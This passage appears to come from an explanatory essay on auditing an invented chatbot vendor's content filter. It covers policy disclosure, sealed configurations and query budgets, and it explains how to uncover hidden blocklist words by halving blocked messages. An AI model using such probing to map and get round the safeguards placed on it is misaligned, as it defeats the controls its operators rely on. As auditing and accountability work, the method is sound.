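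A review of controls can reveal facts that no test can. The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers (MP)* (2026) tell auditors to examine configuration records, check for documentation of changes since the last version, and see whether the vendor can detect unauthorized changes. The invented vendor's records might show who added the name and when. But the review mostly examines whether a company follows a sound procedure, so the vendor could pass if a manager properly approved the name.

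### A staged audit of the invented filter

Suppose a client of the chatbot vendor hires an auditor. Before sending any queries, she asks for the written policy and an outline of the filter's steps that omits their secret contents. She also asks the vendor to warrant that the same rules apply to every account and that no rule singles out a person. The vendor then seals its configuration before seeing any of her test messages.

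An honest outline would already reveal the blocked name and the exemption. A vendor that wanted to hide them would have to lie in a contract or refuse to sign, and a refusal would tell the auditor where to look. If the vendor lies, she has to rely on queries and inspection:

| Rule | Would queries find it? | Rough cost | What would settle the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Blocked name | Yes, if it is among her candidates | 10,000 messages for 10 million names | The file of blocked names |
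| 2. Exempt client | Not from her own account | 400 messages from 400 clients' accounts | The code and the table of exempt accounts |
| 3. Blocklist | Most single words, few phrases | 12,000 messages | The list, read in confidence |
| 4. Card pattern | Yes | 816 messages for the simplified pattern | The pattern itself, which the vendor could publish |
| 5. Abuse classifier | Its error rates, but not its threshold | 4,000 labelled messages | The threshold, internal test results and a warranty on error rates |

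At one message a second, she could send all of these in less than eight hours. Permission and labour are the larger costs.

The exemption shows this best. If the vendor has 400 clients, each could send the same message containing a made-up number that fits the card pattern. The filter would block 399 and let the exempt client's message through. (The blocked name wouldn't work for this test, because step 1 comes before the exemption and applies to everyone.) The messages would take only minutes to send, but persuading all the clients to help could take months. The vendor could quickly show her the table of exempt accounts instead.

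To find the words on a blocklist, a tester can send a vocabulary of 50,000 words in messages of 1,000 words each. When a message is blocked, she can find one blocked word in about ten queries by repeatedly halving the message. She needs another query to check whether the rest of the message is still blocked, and one more to try the suspected word in a friendly sentence, in case the classifier caused the block. Finding 1,000 blocked words therefore takes about 12,000 queries. If the blocklist includes many phrases, she will miss most of those phrases because there are too many possible ones to try.

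The 816 messages for the card pattern are enough only if the vendor has described the pattern's form truthfully. She could check that description by reading one line of the configuration.

An inspector can test the classifier with 3,000 ordinary messages and 1,000 abusive ones. The abusive messages have to be collected separately, because a random sample of 3,000 might contain only 30. At ten seconds each, labelling all 4,000 takes about 11 hours. If the classifier wrongly blocks 2 per cent of the harmless messages, the margin of error on that rate is about half a percentage point. Reading the classifier's weights would add little to this, so she can skip that step.

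During a confidential visit, the inspector then needs to check only the file of names, the table of exempt accounts, the blocklist, and the code that applies them. She can search the two lists by computer and read the code for any other use of the sender's account. Once she finds the name, she can ask for the record of who added it and why, which she could not learn from the queries or the code.

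After the audit, the vendor publishes a new commitment whenever it changes the configuration, even if it only adds one name. The auditor can then ask what changed and repeat only the tests that the change affects. She needs 4,000 fresh messages if the vendor retrains the classifier, but she may only need to read the new entries after a change to the blocklist. But without trusted hardware or spot-check proofs, the vendor could run new rules under the old commitment, so the auditor should keep sending a few hundred messages a month from an ordinary account.
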